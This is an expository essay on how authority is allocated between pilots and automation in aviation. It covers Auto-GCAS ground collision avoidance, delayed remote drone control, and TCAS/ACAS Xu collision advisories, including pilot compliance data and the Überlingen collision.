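Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. The main opposing principle is human-centred automation, which Charles Billings developed at NASA in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) and *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996). The second draws on operating experience with highly automated aircraft, including many incidents and a few serious accidents. In a later book, Billings traced the main problems to the automation's complexity, the coupling between its parts, its autonomy and its opacity, meaning that crews cannot easily see what it is doing or why.

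Two accidents from 1994 illustrate this. On the approach to Nagoya, the pilot of an Airbus A300 unintentionally set the computer to abandon the landing and climb. Still trying to land, the pilot pushed the nose down, but the computer corrected for the push as if it were a disturbance, raising the nose harder until the aircraft stalled and crashed. At Toulouse, an Airbus A330 on a test flight had just taken off when the crew simulated an engine failure. The autopilot had calculated its climb with both engines running, and it kept raising the nose to hold a climb rate that the aircraft could no longer achieve. The captain disconnected it too late to recover. Inagaki describes both accidents but concludes that the human should not always have the final say.

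Inagaki also acknowledges a more general reason for the rule. Designers cannot foresee every event in a system's lifetime, so someone has to adapt the system to the events they missed. Giving a machine final authority takes control away from that person just when something unforeseen happens.

But adapting takes time, and the argument for machine authority concerns emergencies that leave almost none. Inagaki and Sheridan add that, as a matter of fairness, it makes little sense to hold a person responsible for an accident they had no chance to respond to merely because the rules gave them all the authority, although the law may do so anyway. The Nagoya and Toulouse autopilots also differed from a protective function, which has one trigger and one purpose. They were carrying out flying tasks that the crews had set, in modes that the crews misunderstood.

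Opacity remains a problem even for a protective function, because a remote pilot may see an unexplained turn on the screen and try to correct it. Inagaki proposes adding a level 6.5 to Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer tells the human what it is about to do and then does it, with no chance to veto. The announcement reduces the surprise without delaying the action. He also argues that an automatic life-saving action is acceptable if the operator approved such actions beforehand, which preserves some human authority by letting the operator exercise it before the flight.

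Researchers continue to work on human-centred automation, particularly for tasks that give people more time to respond. In 2026 Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues described an assistant for air traffic controllers that adapts to changing demand and is meant to preserve the controllers' engagement and authority.

### Authority that depends on the time left

The conclusion and the opposing principle both assign authority once, whereas Inagaki's model of a rejected takeoff assigns it according to the aircraft's speed when the engine failure warning appears. The warning may be false, and the pilot needs time to respond and may misjudge it or fail to decide. An undecided pilot either trusts the warning and treats the engine as failed, or distrusts it and treats the engine as working. Wrong and late decisions cause losses that depend on the situation. The model compares the expected loss from an automated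 decision with that from the pilot's.

Well below decision speed, the pilot does better because there is still time to recognise a false warning. Closer to decision speed, the answer depends on the numbers. When the warning comes too late for either the pilot or the machine to start braking in time, the machine does better because it always continues the takeoff. That is the right decision at that point, and the pilot may not realise that it is too late to stop.

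Inagaki therefore concludes that go/no-go decisions should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. In every part of the model, a pilot who doubts a warning does better to distrust it and continue the takeoff.

The difficult case for the machine-authority argument is the brief stretch in between, before decision speed, when the machine could start braking in time and no human could. Premise 1 holds fully there, but the model gives no fixed answer about who should decide, because stopping at high speed for a false warning can be worse than continuing. Where continuing is the only safe choice, a pilot who gets a "Go" message does as well as the machine in the model, which removes the reason to take the decision away from the pilot.

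The delay on the link would make this stretch longer for a remote pilot. The problem is rare in the accident figures that Inagaki cites, which date from the 1990s and cover crews on board. Crews rejected one takeoff in 3,000, and one rejection in 1,000 ended in an overrun accident or incident. In 58% of those cases, the crew had rejected the takeoff above decision speed.

*Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) computes how long a drone at risk of collision can safely wait for a delayed command. A round trip over the link takes between 0.2 and 10 seconds. Every second, the drone either waits or lets its onboard system manoeuvre. The program's inputs are the other aircraft's relative position, speed and heading, and a list of probable course changes. It awards a point for each second of waiting and none for manoeuvring, and subtracts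 a penalty that grows as the aircraft get closer. The strategy with the best expected score gives waiting times mostly between 5 and 10 seconds, with less time for head-on encounters than for aircraft approaching from behind.

In flight, the drone waits for the pilot if the map allows at least 4 seconds and no loss of safe separation is expected. Otherwise the onboard system takes over. If the pilot's command arrives late but is still safe, the drone follows it. If the command is no longer safe, the drone looks first for a safe manoeuvre in the direction the pilot chose, then for one in the same plane (horizontal or vertical), and finally for any safe manoeuvre. A pilot who commands a left turn may therefore get a sharper left turn.

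Tabassum and Bai ran 10,000 simulated encounters with a computer model in place of the pilot. With random delays averaging about 5 seconds, an onboard system that waited for late commands took control 88% less often than one that stepped in as soon as a command was missing, and the drone received 16% more of the pilot's commands. When the waiting system had to change a late command, it kept the pilot's chosen direction about 84% of the time. There were no near mid-air collisions, but 10,000 encounters are too few to rule out a rate as high as about three in 10,000. Waiting reduced the number of encounters that lost the required separation, but increased the share of simulated time that the aircraft spent too close together by about a fifth.

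The simulation does not show that the pilot's manoeuvres were safer than the machine's. The program waits only because Tabassum and Bai gave it a point for each second of waiting. Their method finds how much human involvement the time available allows, but someone still has to decide how many points that involvement is worth.

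## Automatic ground collision avoidance

Tabassum and Bai's drone waits for a late command because their program awards points for waiting. Auto-GCAS, which flies fighter aircraft away from the ground, also waits, starting its recovery only when one started much later would fail. The delay keeps it out of the pilot's way and helps with premise 3, the problem of knowing whether a human is already responding.

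### From a position on the map to a pull-up

Auto-GCAS protects working aircraft from flying into the ground, an accident called controlled flight into terrain. This can happen when a fighter pilot blacks out because a hard turn drains blood from the brain, loses all sense of which way is up, or concentrates on a target for too long.

A US defence study of 2005–06 found that the rate of ground collisions had not changed despite numerous new ground-warning systems (cited in Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2011, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*). An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, a disoriented one may respond wrongly, and some pilots switched the equipment off because it warned them too often.

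Auto-GCAS repeats the same steps throughout the flight:

1. Navigation sensors fix the aircraft's position, and the software finds that position on a digital terrain map stored on board.
2. The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby terrain from the map.
4. It compares the path with the profile, allowing for errors in the map, the sensors and the prediction.
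5. If the recovery is about to become impossible, the flight controls roll the aircraft's wings level and pull up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot gets control back as soon as the aircraft is clear.

The first version, from 1984, used a radar altimeter instead of a map and worked in only part of the F-16's range of flight conditions. Engineers added a map in the early 1990s, and the first version to cover the full range flew in 1998.

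### Why leaving the pilot alone comes before avoiding the ground

The designers ranked three requirements, which Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* gives in the Air Force's wording. The highest is to do no harm, meaning the system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed its limits or the pilot's, or enter a dangerous situation. The second is not to interfere with low flying, weapons delivery, air combat or close formation. The third is to prevent the collision.

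This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, even though a needless pull-up usually takes only a few seconds of the pilot's time and a missed one can be fatal. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, written by developers of open-source versions for civil aircraft, explains that pilots will switch the system off if it keeps interfering. A system that could prevent 98% of crashes but is off half the time prevents 49%, far fewer than one that could prevent only 90% but is always left on. Needless pull-ups may also distract or disorient a pilot and so contribute to an accident.

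The ranking means that the system does nothing when in doubt. For instance, the software inhibits itself if it cannot verify the readings from the sensors that measure the aircraft's orientation, because a pull-up based on a wrong reading could steer the aircraft into the ground. The designers accept some missed activations to reduce this risk.

### Inferring incapacity from inaction

To keep the system from interfering with pilots, the engineers had to find out when a pilot would consider a recovery too early. Earlier efforts had defined this by height above the ground, but in a 1997 flight-test programme, part of a joint effort with Sweden, the engineers measured it in time.

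Pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Niedober and colleagues found that pilots accept an automatic recovery only if it uses much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre and begins no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still miss the ground.

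Both conditions matter, as a simplified calculation shows. If an aircraft dives towards flat ground at constant speed with its wings level, the height it loses while pulling out is

height lost = (v² / g) × ln((n − cos γ) / (n − 1))

where v is its speed, g is gravitational acceleration, n is the strength of the pull in g, and γ is the dive angle. A real recovery takes more height, because the aircraft has to roll level and build up to the full pull.

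| Aircraft in a 30-degree dive | Height at the last possible moment | Height 1.5 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter at 400 knots, pulling 5 g | 470 ft | 970 ft |
| Fighter at 400 knots, pulling 2 g | 1,780 ft | 2,290 ft |
| Small drone at 40 knots, pulling 2 g | 18 ft | 68 ft |

A fighter pilot who plans to pull 5 g can comfortably wait until about 970 feet to begin recovering. An automatic recovery at 2 g would have to begin by 1,780 feet, so it would always interrupt that pilot. To avoid this, the automatic manoeuvre has to be about as hard as the pilot's own.

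The engineers also used the 1.5 seconds as their error budget. If errors in the map, sensors and prediction add up to more than 1.5 seconds of flight, the system must either act earlier than the pilot wants or risk acting too late to save the aircraft.

The same tests let Auto-GCAS work without measuring the pilot's condition. If alert pilots almost always pull up before the last 1.5 seconds, a pilot who has not done so is probably unconscious, disoriented or distracted, and needs the same help in each case. Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot who helped develop the system, told Aviation Today that 1.5 seconds was the last point at which an aware pilot could still prevent a crash. The experiment measured how long pilots were willing to wait, which is slightly different. The inference therefore depends on pilots behaving as the test pilots did, and a pilot who deliberately flies closer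 to the ground will get a nuisance activation.

Waiting thus removes much of the difficulty in premise 3. In an F-16 the pilot's commands reach the flight controls at once, so the system can detect whether a recovery has begun without having to predict whether one is on its way.

### Twelve or thirteen pilots

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. According to Shapiro, the aircraft fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor called "Two recover" over the radio. With less than four seconds left before impact, Auto-GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up. The instructor did not know whether the student or the computer had recovered the aircraft until they watched the cockpit display recording. According to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, the student regained consciousness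 during the recovery and pulled harder.

The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014, and by 2016 more than 600 had it. F-35s followed in 2019, seven years ahead of schedule, according to *Air Force F-35s Are Getting Ground Collision Avoidance Tech 7 Years Early* (2019). In 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare aircraft.

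The May 2016 rescue was the fourth. Aviation Today put the total at seven aircraft and eight pilots in 2018, and the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, counted ten aircraft and eleven pilots after a rescue in July 2020. The laboratory's highest count, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is eleven aircraft and twelve pilots. Lockheed Martin counts twelve aircraft and thirteen pilots, but both pages are undated. The laboratory's later *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) gives no total.

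Shapiro reports that the Air Force, using past accident rates, expected the system to save ten pilots and at least fourteen aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. It saved more than ten pilots in under six years. Perhaps the forecast was too low, or pilots now fly closer to the ground because they trust the system. Some of the rescued pilots might have recovered without the system, though that seems unlikely for one who was unconscious four seconds from impact.

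A better measure is the number of crashes that still happen. The FAA VAIL Project states that F-16s with Auto-GCAS had gone more than eight years without a controlled flight into terrain. Before the system, these crashes caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin and Weber put their share of aircraft losses at 26%, while the Air Force Research Laboratory puts it at roughly half. Even at the lower figure, eight years without one is strong evidence for the system, though the claim comes from people who develop such systems.

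*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the often-quoted claim that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 ground collisions as a design goal, set against past accidents. In flight tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If each recovery were an independent trial, that would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 560. But testers choose the conditions, which may not resemble those of accidents.

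The zero also leaves out crashes that Auto-GCAS was never meant to prevent. It does not prevent collisions between aircraft, which the Air Force Research Laboratory says account for about 24% of F-16 losses. A design that switches off when the landing gear is down, so that the aircraft can land, cannot prevent a crash on final approach.

### What made test pilots trust it

Pilots had reason to dislike a system that takes the controls from them. Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base who had worked with Auto-GCAS to find out why they had come to accept it. Each session lasted between 20 minutes and an hour.

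The pilots' main concern was that automation would interfere with a mission, and they became much more accepting once they saw that the system did not activate needlessly. Seeing it work in tests also helped, as did its use of the recovery manoeuvre they had trained to fly themselves. They also liked two arrows on the cockpit display that move together as the danger grows and meet when the system is about to act.

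Niedober and colleagues asked test pilots and 15 engineers how much authority an automatic ground collision avoidance system should have. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, 65% of the pilots and 80% of the engineers chose level 7, at which the computer acts first and then informs the human. Most of these pilots therefore did not insist on the traditional rule that the pilot has final authority when the ground was a second or two away.

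The evidence is clearly biased. These were test pilots, whose job was to examine the system and who saw it work many times. Mark Skoog of NASA, who co-authored both studies, also managed a project to adapt the technology. Fifteen interviews can show why people came to trust a system, but not how common that trust is in ordinary squadrons.

Too much trust would also be a problem. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes the system will always save them might fly more aggressively or use the arrows to judge how low they can go.

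Little of this applies directly to a remote pilot, who does not feel the pull-up. Because of the link delay, arrows on a ground display might not meet until after the aircraft had begun its recovery. Needless activations probably matter for drones too, since operators can usually find a way to disable a function that keeps ruining flights.

### Light aircraft and the trouble with landing

Small private aircraft have far more accidents than airliners. Their accidents killed 414 people in the United States in 2019. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that automatic ground collision avoidance might prevent up to a quarter of the fatal accidents. The FAA-sponsored study tested NASA software adapted for the Cessna 172, a common four-seater.

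A light aircraft cannot climb like a fighter, but it flies slowly and can turn tightly. The software therefore predicts three escapes, which are a climb straight ahead, a climbing turn to the left and a climbing turn to the right. As the aircraft nears the terrain, these escapes become unsafe one by one, and the system flies the last safe one. This gives the pilot as long as possible to react, but it leaves no alternative if the map or the prediction is wrong about that escape.

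The researchers simulated more than 60,000 situations, and the aircraft avoided the ground in 98.45% of those that called for a recovery. Many of the failures happened in steep mountains at speeds near the stall, where the wings are close to losing lift. Left turns had the lowest success rate, 96.61%, and the software's predictions were also least accurate for them.

To measure needless activations, the team ran the software on recorded flights of Cessna 172s near Van Nuys, a busy airport in Los Angeles, from January to April 2021. None of these aircraft had the system. Of 8,241 flight segments, 34% would have had at least one needless activation. The software activated 6,757 times over 3,377 hours, or about twice an hour.

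Most of the activations happened near runways. In the data, a landing looks much like a slow crash, because an aircraft descending at 600 feet per minute is ten seconds from the ground at 100 feet. A fighter pilot signals a landing by lowering the wheels, but most Cessna 172s have fixed wheels, so the NASA software instead has a list of runways and ignores threats inside a rectangle around each one. In the March data, this raised the share of flights without an activation from 40% to 66%. Most of the remaining activations were just outside the rectangles, often when student pilots practised repeated landings. Some were false, because errors in the recorded position placed an aircraft beside the runway it was using.

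Near a runway, an unwanted manoeuvre would be dangerous because the aircraft is slow and low and may be close to others. A breach of the second requirement can therefore quickly become a breach of the first.

The true rate may differ from these figures because the recordings gave each aircraft's position about once a second, and the researchers had to estimate its bank angle and ignore the wind. They also judged that several activations on one training flight, which included practice emergency landings, were warranted.

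*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), from a separate FAA-sponsored project, drew on 61.3 hours of test flights in a light aircraft with an earlier version of the NASA software. It reports few nuisance activations, including near airports, whereas a rate of two an hour would have produced about 120. The flights do not refute the larger study, because the software version, sensors and pilots all differed.

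Hook and colleagues also found that most activations in their simulations began with a comfortable gap between the aircraft and the terrain. Some of the 98.45% protection rate therefore comes from acting early. Shrinking the gap to reduce needless activations may also reduce protection, so the protection rate and the rate of needless activations are hard to interpret separately.

LeClair and colleagues would let a civil system act much earlier than a fighter's system does. Air Force flight testers treat a dive as low-risk if the pilot has more than 8 seconds to begin a recovery, and as high-risk if the pilot has less than 2.5. Below 1.5 seconds, they require a trusted automatic recovery. Based on limited flight tests, LeClair and colleagues judge it acceptable for the system to activate 4 to 10 seconds before the last moment for recovery when a civilian pilot is disoriented. Niedober and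 colleagues had argued that the 1.5-second limit applies to every aircraft, because the strength of the recovery already accounts for differences in performance. But that limit came from fighter test pilots who were flying at the ground on purpose. Few private pilots do so except to land, so an earlier recovery would interrupt little of their flying.

Airliner makers have been less interested. Aviation Today reported in 2018 that Boeing saw no demand or safety benefit and wanted pilots to stay in full control during a pull-up. Airbus had studied the idea but was not pursuing it. Flynn expected commercial aircraft to adopt the system anyway.

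### When nobody on board can be interrupted

NASA tried the technology on a small drone to show that the same software could work on a hobby-grade aircraft and a multi-million-dollar fighter, the project's chief engineer explained in sUAS News' *Are These the DROIDs You’re Looking For?* (2011). The team turned the software into a smartphone app and connected the phone to the drone's autopilot. In test flights in May 2012, the drone repeatedly pulled up or turned sharply away from mountains and ridges, according to UAS Vision's *NASA Auto-GCAS Flight Tests on DROID UAS Declared a Success*. Skoog told The Air Cache that with the phone on board, the drone no longer needed constant contact with its ground station.

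The tests showed that a drone can avoid terrain by itself with little computing power. They did not establish when it should do so if the pilot is on the ground.

If an F-16 pilot has not pulled up 1.5 seconds before the last moment to avoid a crash, that is good evidence that something is wrong with the pilot. The same inaction is weak evidence about a remote pilot, because an alert pilot's command may still be on its way over the radio link. Even with NASA's "Send" button, drone pilots took almost 3 seconds on average to answer an advisory, so one who first notices the danger 1.5 seconds before the last moment is probably too late.

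That strengthens the case for acting earlier. Suppose a remote pilot needs 5 seconds to respond, including the link delay. Once the drone is less than 5 seconds from its last possible recovery, a pilot who has not begun to respond can no longer save it. The drone might wait about another second for a command already on its way, but waiting until 1.5 seconds before that point gives the pilot no further chance to help.

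Small drones also have less room for error. In the earlier example, 1.5 seconds equaled about 500 feet of height for the fighter and 50 feet for the drone. Errors in a terrain map or a satellite position are just as large for a slow aircraft, and a map may leave out trees, cranes and new buildings. Starting 5 seconds before the last moment would give the drone about 170 feet.

But early activation could make some jobs impossible. A drone that inspects a bridge or delivers a parcel spends much of its time within a few seconds of hitting something. Waiting to activate still makes sense for these jobs, because the pilot's task matters even if the pilot is elsewhere. A sensible design would use a wide margin in cruise and a narrow one near a planned landing or inspection site. A drone that follows a stored route has the information to adjust its margin this way, and its operator can also check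 the route against the terrain before take-off. That check could have caught the faulty lost-link route that Hobbs describes, without any emergency manoeuvre.

Landing would be harder than for the Cessnas, since delivery drones descend into gardens and car parks that aren't on any list of runways. At the Cessnas' rate of two needless activations an hour, a person supervising 20 drones would see one every 90 seconds, and would soon stop checking whether any activation was real.

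The ranking of the requirements should also be reconsidered for aircraft with no pilot on board. Avoiding interference ranked above avoiding the ground partly because fighter pilots could switch off a system that interfered with their flying. A regulator can require a drone operator to keep the system on, as the FAA required automatic emergency actions in its waiver for Wing, which would make disuse much less of a concern. For a small drone over an empty field, a sudden climb into the path of a crewed aircraft could do more harm than a missed activation. A pilotless air taxi has passengers to save and no pilot on board to interrupt, so recovering several seconds early would do little harm beyond making the passengers uncomfortable.

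## Automatic responses to collision warnings between aircraft

Collision avoidance systems cannot wait as long as Auto-GCAS does because another aircraft, unlike mapped terrain, can turn, climb or begin its own escape at any moment. They issue a resolution advisory (RA) with roughly half a minute left, when it is often unclear whether the two aircraft would collide.

### From rules to tables

TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, uses rules to decide which manoeuvre to advise. It extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and, if the aircraft would come too close, works out how much separation a standard climb and a standard descent would each provide. It picks the better direction and then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves a large enough gap, as Katz and colleagues explain. The full system has many more rules, and even a small change to them needs extensive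 analysis. TCAS also produces many unnecessary advisories now that the airspace is busier than the system's designers assumed.

ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, replaces most of the rules with tables of numbers. In flight, ACAS Xu works in four steps:

1. It combines radar, position broadcasts and transponder replies to estimate where the other aircraft is and how it is moving. The result is a set of possible situations, each with a weight for how likely it is.
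2. For each possible situation, it looks up the cost of every manoeuvre and averages the costs by weight.
3. It adds further costs for matters the tables leave out, such as the danger of descending close to the ground.
4. It selects the manoeuvre with the lowest total, which may be to do nothing yet.

A computer fills in the tables long before the flight. It starts from closest approach, where a collision has a very high penalty, and works backwards one step at a time. For each situation and possible manoeuvre at each step, it calculates which situations are likely to follow and averages their penalties. The calculation assumes that the other aircraft may speed up, slow down or change course at random, and that the pilot's delay in responding varies.

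Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory also carries a small penalty. Without these penalties, the system would order manoeuvres even when a collision was very unlikely. They serve the same purpose as K, the earlier ratio of the harm of a crash to the harm of a false action, so the tables include a judgement about how many needless manoeuvres are worth accepting to prevent one collision. Developers spent 15 months tuning ACAS X to balance safety against unnecessary alerts.

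An example with invented penalties shows why the system sometimes waits. Another aircraft is approaching at nearly the same altitude, and the sensor data do not yet show whether it will pass above or below.

| Manoeuvre | Cost if it passes above | Cost if it passes below | Average if "above" is 70% likely | Average if "above" is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 40 | 2 | 28.6 | 36.2 |
| Descend | 2 | 40 | 13.4 | 5.8 |
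| Wait | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

At 70%, waiting is the best choice, because a descent might put the drone in the other aircraft's path. At 90%, descending is clearly better. In a real table, waiting would also become a worse choice as the aircraft got closer. Katz and colleagues point out that if a collision is so close that neither a climb nor a descent can prevent it, the best choice in the solved tables is no advisory at all.

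ACAS Xu has separate models for vertical and horizontal manoeuvres. A single model would have been too large to solve, according to Stroeve and colleagues, and the separate tables still take up 5 gigabytes. The vertical model uses the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until horizontal separation is lost. The horizontal model uses distance, bearing, relative heading, both speeds, the previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost. When both models issue an advisory, the pilot gets a combined climb and turn. Pilots took 9 seconds to enter this kind of advisory by hand.

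### Stopping two aircraft from making the same escape

Two aircraft that both climb to avoid each other may still collide. If both have TCAS or ACAS X, they coordinate through their transponders, each of which has a unique address. The aircraft with the lower address chooses its manoeuvre first and sends the other a message, such as "Do Not Climb" or "Do Not Turn Left". The second aircraft's system then adds a very large penalty to the forbidden manoeuvres and chooses from the rest.

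Coordinating climbs and descents is simple because the aircraft should always go opposite ways. Turns are harder to coordinate because the best combination depends on how the aircraft meet. Two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn the same way, such as to their own right, while an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it. When paths cross at an angle, the best combination is less obvious, so ACAS Xu has another precalculated table just for choosing the message.

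When several aircraft threaten the drone at once, ACAS X finds the worst outcome of each manoeuvre across all the threats and chooses the manoeuvre whose worst outcome is least bad. If two aircraft are equally close on either side, turning left and turning right can look equally dangerous, and the system may select neither.

The drone's system cannot coordinate avoidance maneuvers with an aircraft that lacks the necessary equipment, and that aircraft's pilot may not have seen the drone. In that case, the system relies entirely on its estimate of what the other aircraft will probably do.

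### What changes when the autopilot flies the advisory

In the automatic mode, the autopilot flies the same advisory without waiting for the remote pilot. Stroeve and colleagues describe the automatic response as optional, and the pilot may override it. The industry published its first standards for ACAS Xu in December 2020, according to *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* by Sagetech, which makes such equipment.

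Scheff lists draft requirements for the automatic mode from an industry committee in 2018. The aircraft must begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds. The pilot needs a ready way to disarm the function without disturbing the rest of the autopilot, and a clear display of what the autopilot is doing. The aircraft continues the manoeuvre until the danger has passed, the pilot disengages the function, the aircraft enters a region where the system inhibits advisories, or a more urgent warning appears, such as one for an imminent stall. The pilot must be able to see when the aircraft cannot climb or descend as fast as the advisory requires.

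Five seconds is no faster than the standards expect of a human, so the gain is mostly in consistency, although an autopilot can respond much faster than the limit.

The tables may not be ideal for an autopilot. They allow for a human pilot's uncertain delay in responding. If the response were reliably prompt, the system might wait longer, as Auto-GCAS does, and issue fewer unnecessary advisories. The tables also penalize unnecessary advisories partly because such advisories erode pilots' trust, which matters less when an autopilot flies the response.

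A pilot who is already manoeuvring can also miss an advisory. Bleakley and Sunil, in *Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities*, describe simulations at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre in which a military drone pilot flew a SkyGuardian, a large propeller-driven drone, around Rotterdam airport. In one scenario an airliner began its descent too early, and the first alert came only 18 seconds before closest approach. The pilot started a left turn. Seconds later TCAS issued an advisory to monitor vertical speed, which only forbids certain climbs or descents. The pilot did not notice it and kept turning.

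The turn widened the closest approach from 0.3 to 0.7 nautical miles, but it took the drone three miles off course and surprised the controller, who expected a vertical manoeuvre. An autopilot would have had nothing to do in this case, because the advisory required no change. If the advisory had required a climb or descent, the autopilot would have moved the aircraft vertically while the pilot was still turning it. Bleakley and Sunil recommend that the pilot stop the earlier manoeuvre and follow the advisory.

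### How often crews follow their advisories

The main evidence for letting the autopilot respond comes from airliners, whose crews often respond badly to collision warnings. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) studied a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The recordings covered more than nine million flight hours. They assessed 1,176 advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, long enough for a crew to respond.

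They measured compliance in two ways. The strict method compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed that the advisory demanded. The lenient method allowed for a five-second reaction and for the time an aircraft needs to change from, say, a climb to a descent. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, gives the overall results:

| Response | Strict, after 8 s | Lenient, after 8 s | Strict, after 12 s | Lenient, after 12 s |
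|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct vertical speed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% | 17% | 1% |

The strict method probably overcounts opposite responses, because an aircraft that was climbing when told to descend may still be climbing 8 seconds later even if the crew is responding correctly. The lenient figures are therefore the better guide to what pilots did, but even by that method, only about half of the responses were correct.

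Crews complied least with advisories to climb or descend, at no more than 33% by either method. Under the lenient method, about 40% of crews moved the right way but too weakly. An autopilot would easily correct this because it flies the vertical speed it receives. More than half of the crews responded wrongly when an advisory changed to a stronger manoeuvre or reversed direction, which is when a prompt response matters most.

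The radar tracking software updated every four seconds, so the timing is imprecise, and the study did not investigate why crews failed to comply. But advisories that crews followed correctly increased the vertical distance between the aircraft, so the poor responses reduced safety.

Pilots report a much higher rate of compliance than the radar figures show. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a poster about a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, reports that they had not followed 15% of their advisories, mainly because they could see the other aircraft. Some of the difference is probably due to pilots who believed they had followed an advisory but had climbed or descended too gently.

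Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, describe an early experiment in which pilots flew simulated landings on closely spaced parallel runways, where an aircraft on the other approach could stray towards their own. A modified TCAS reduced losses of safe separation, but pilots did not follow it in 40% of the approaches, and safe separation was lost more often in those approaches. The pilots seemed to judge the danger by simpler criteria than the system used.

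In a follow-up, when the display showed the system's criteria, twelve people, none of them airline pilots, reacted closer to its timing. Pritchett and Hansman suggest that pilots check a command when they fear the system will fail, when they think it lacks information they have, or when they trust their own judgement more. Checking takes time even if the pilot then complies.

### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with a crew of two were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

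TCAS had chosen two compatible manoeuvres, but the plan failed because only one crew followed its instruction. If the Boeing had also ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev's descent would probably have separated them, so partial compliance can be worse than none. Katz and colleagues also blame the design of TCAS, which predicts the future on fixed assumptions and works badly when a crew acts differently.

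Pilots must now give priority to an advisory over a controller's instructions. A controller who knows that an aircraft is responding to an advisory must stop giving it instructions to keep it apart from other aircraft. An automatic response in the Tupolev would have started the climb whatever the controller said, unless the crew had overridden it.

Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and follow their advisories. Of 1,000 encounters that would otherwise end in a collision, about 125 would still do so in the first case and 16 in the second. If one of two equipped crews ignored its advisory in 30% of encounters, and its aircraft then did no better than an unequipped one, about 49 collisions would remain, about three times as many as with full compliance. The number would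 be higher if some crews manoeuvred the wrong way.

An automatic response would not have prevented the January 2025 collision between a regional jet and a US Army helicopter over Washington, D.C., the first mid-air collision involving a passenger jet anywhere in nine years. TCAS worked as designed, and the jet was too low for it to issue an RA, so an autopilot would have had no RA to follow. The 2022 European study also found that 1.4% of airline flights in a two-week sample had no working TCAS, and another 0.6% spent at least five minutes at cruising heights in a mode that gives warnings but no RAs.

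### Airliners that fly their own advisories

*Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that Airbus equipped the A380 and A350 to climb or descend in response to collision warnings without any action by the pilots, partly because it worried that crews would respond too slowly or wrongly. Airbus cites the poor European compliance figures in a safety article on the function. The function links TCAS to the autopilot and to the flight director, the display that shows a pilot how to steer. If the autopilot is on, it flies the advisory. Otherwise the pilot follows the display.

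The European radar study found little difference between the 13 groups of aircraft it compared, but it cannot show how well automatic responses work in service because it did not include the A380 or A350. The experimental evidence is mixed. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that automatic responses increased full compliance but greatly reduced compliance with climbs that cross the other aircraft's altitude.

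Airline pilots' failure to follow some collision advisories is a weaker argument for automating a drone's response than it first appears. The most common reason they give for ignoring an advisory is that they can see the other aircraft, and a remote pilot has no cockpit window to look through. Stroeve and colleagues note that the drone pilots in NASA's 2019 simulation followed 94% of vertical advisories and 94% of first turns, though they ignored many later changes of heading. But those pilots were expecting conflicts, and airline crews might also do well in a simulator. Remote pilots may also have other reasons to disagree with an advisory. Bleakley and Sunil's drone pilot had a more detailed picture of the traffic than most cockpits provide, and a pilot with that information may prefer their own solution.

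The case for the automatic mode on a drone therefore depends more on delay and lost links than on pilots disobeying advisories. The Airbus precedent helps show that regulators and crews can accept an autopilot that flies advisories. Like the record of Auto-GCAS, it provides less evidence about supervision from the ground.

### Why the pilot takes over again after the advisory

An aircraft can follow an RA without permission from air traffic control, but it normally needs permission to return to its course. Once the two aircraft are clear of each other, the remote pilot usually has time to request that permission by radio. The first premise of the argument for machine authority, that the human cannot respond in time, then no longer holds.

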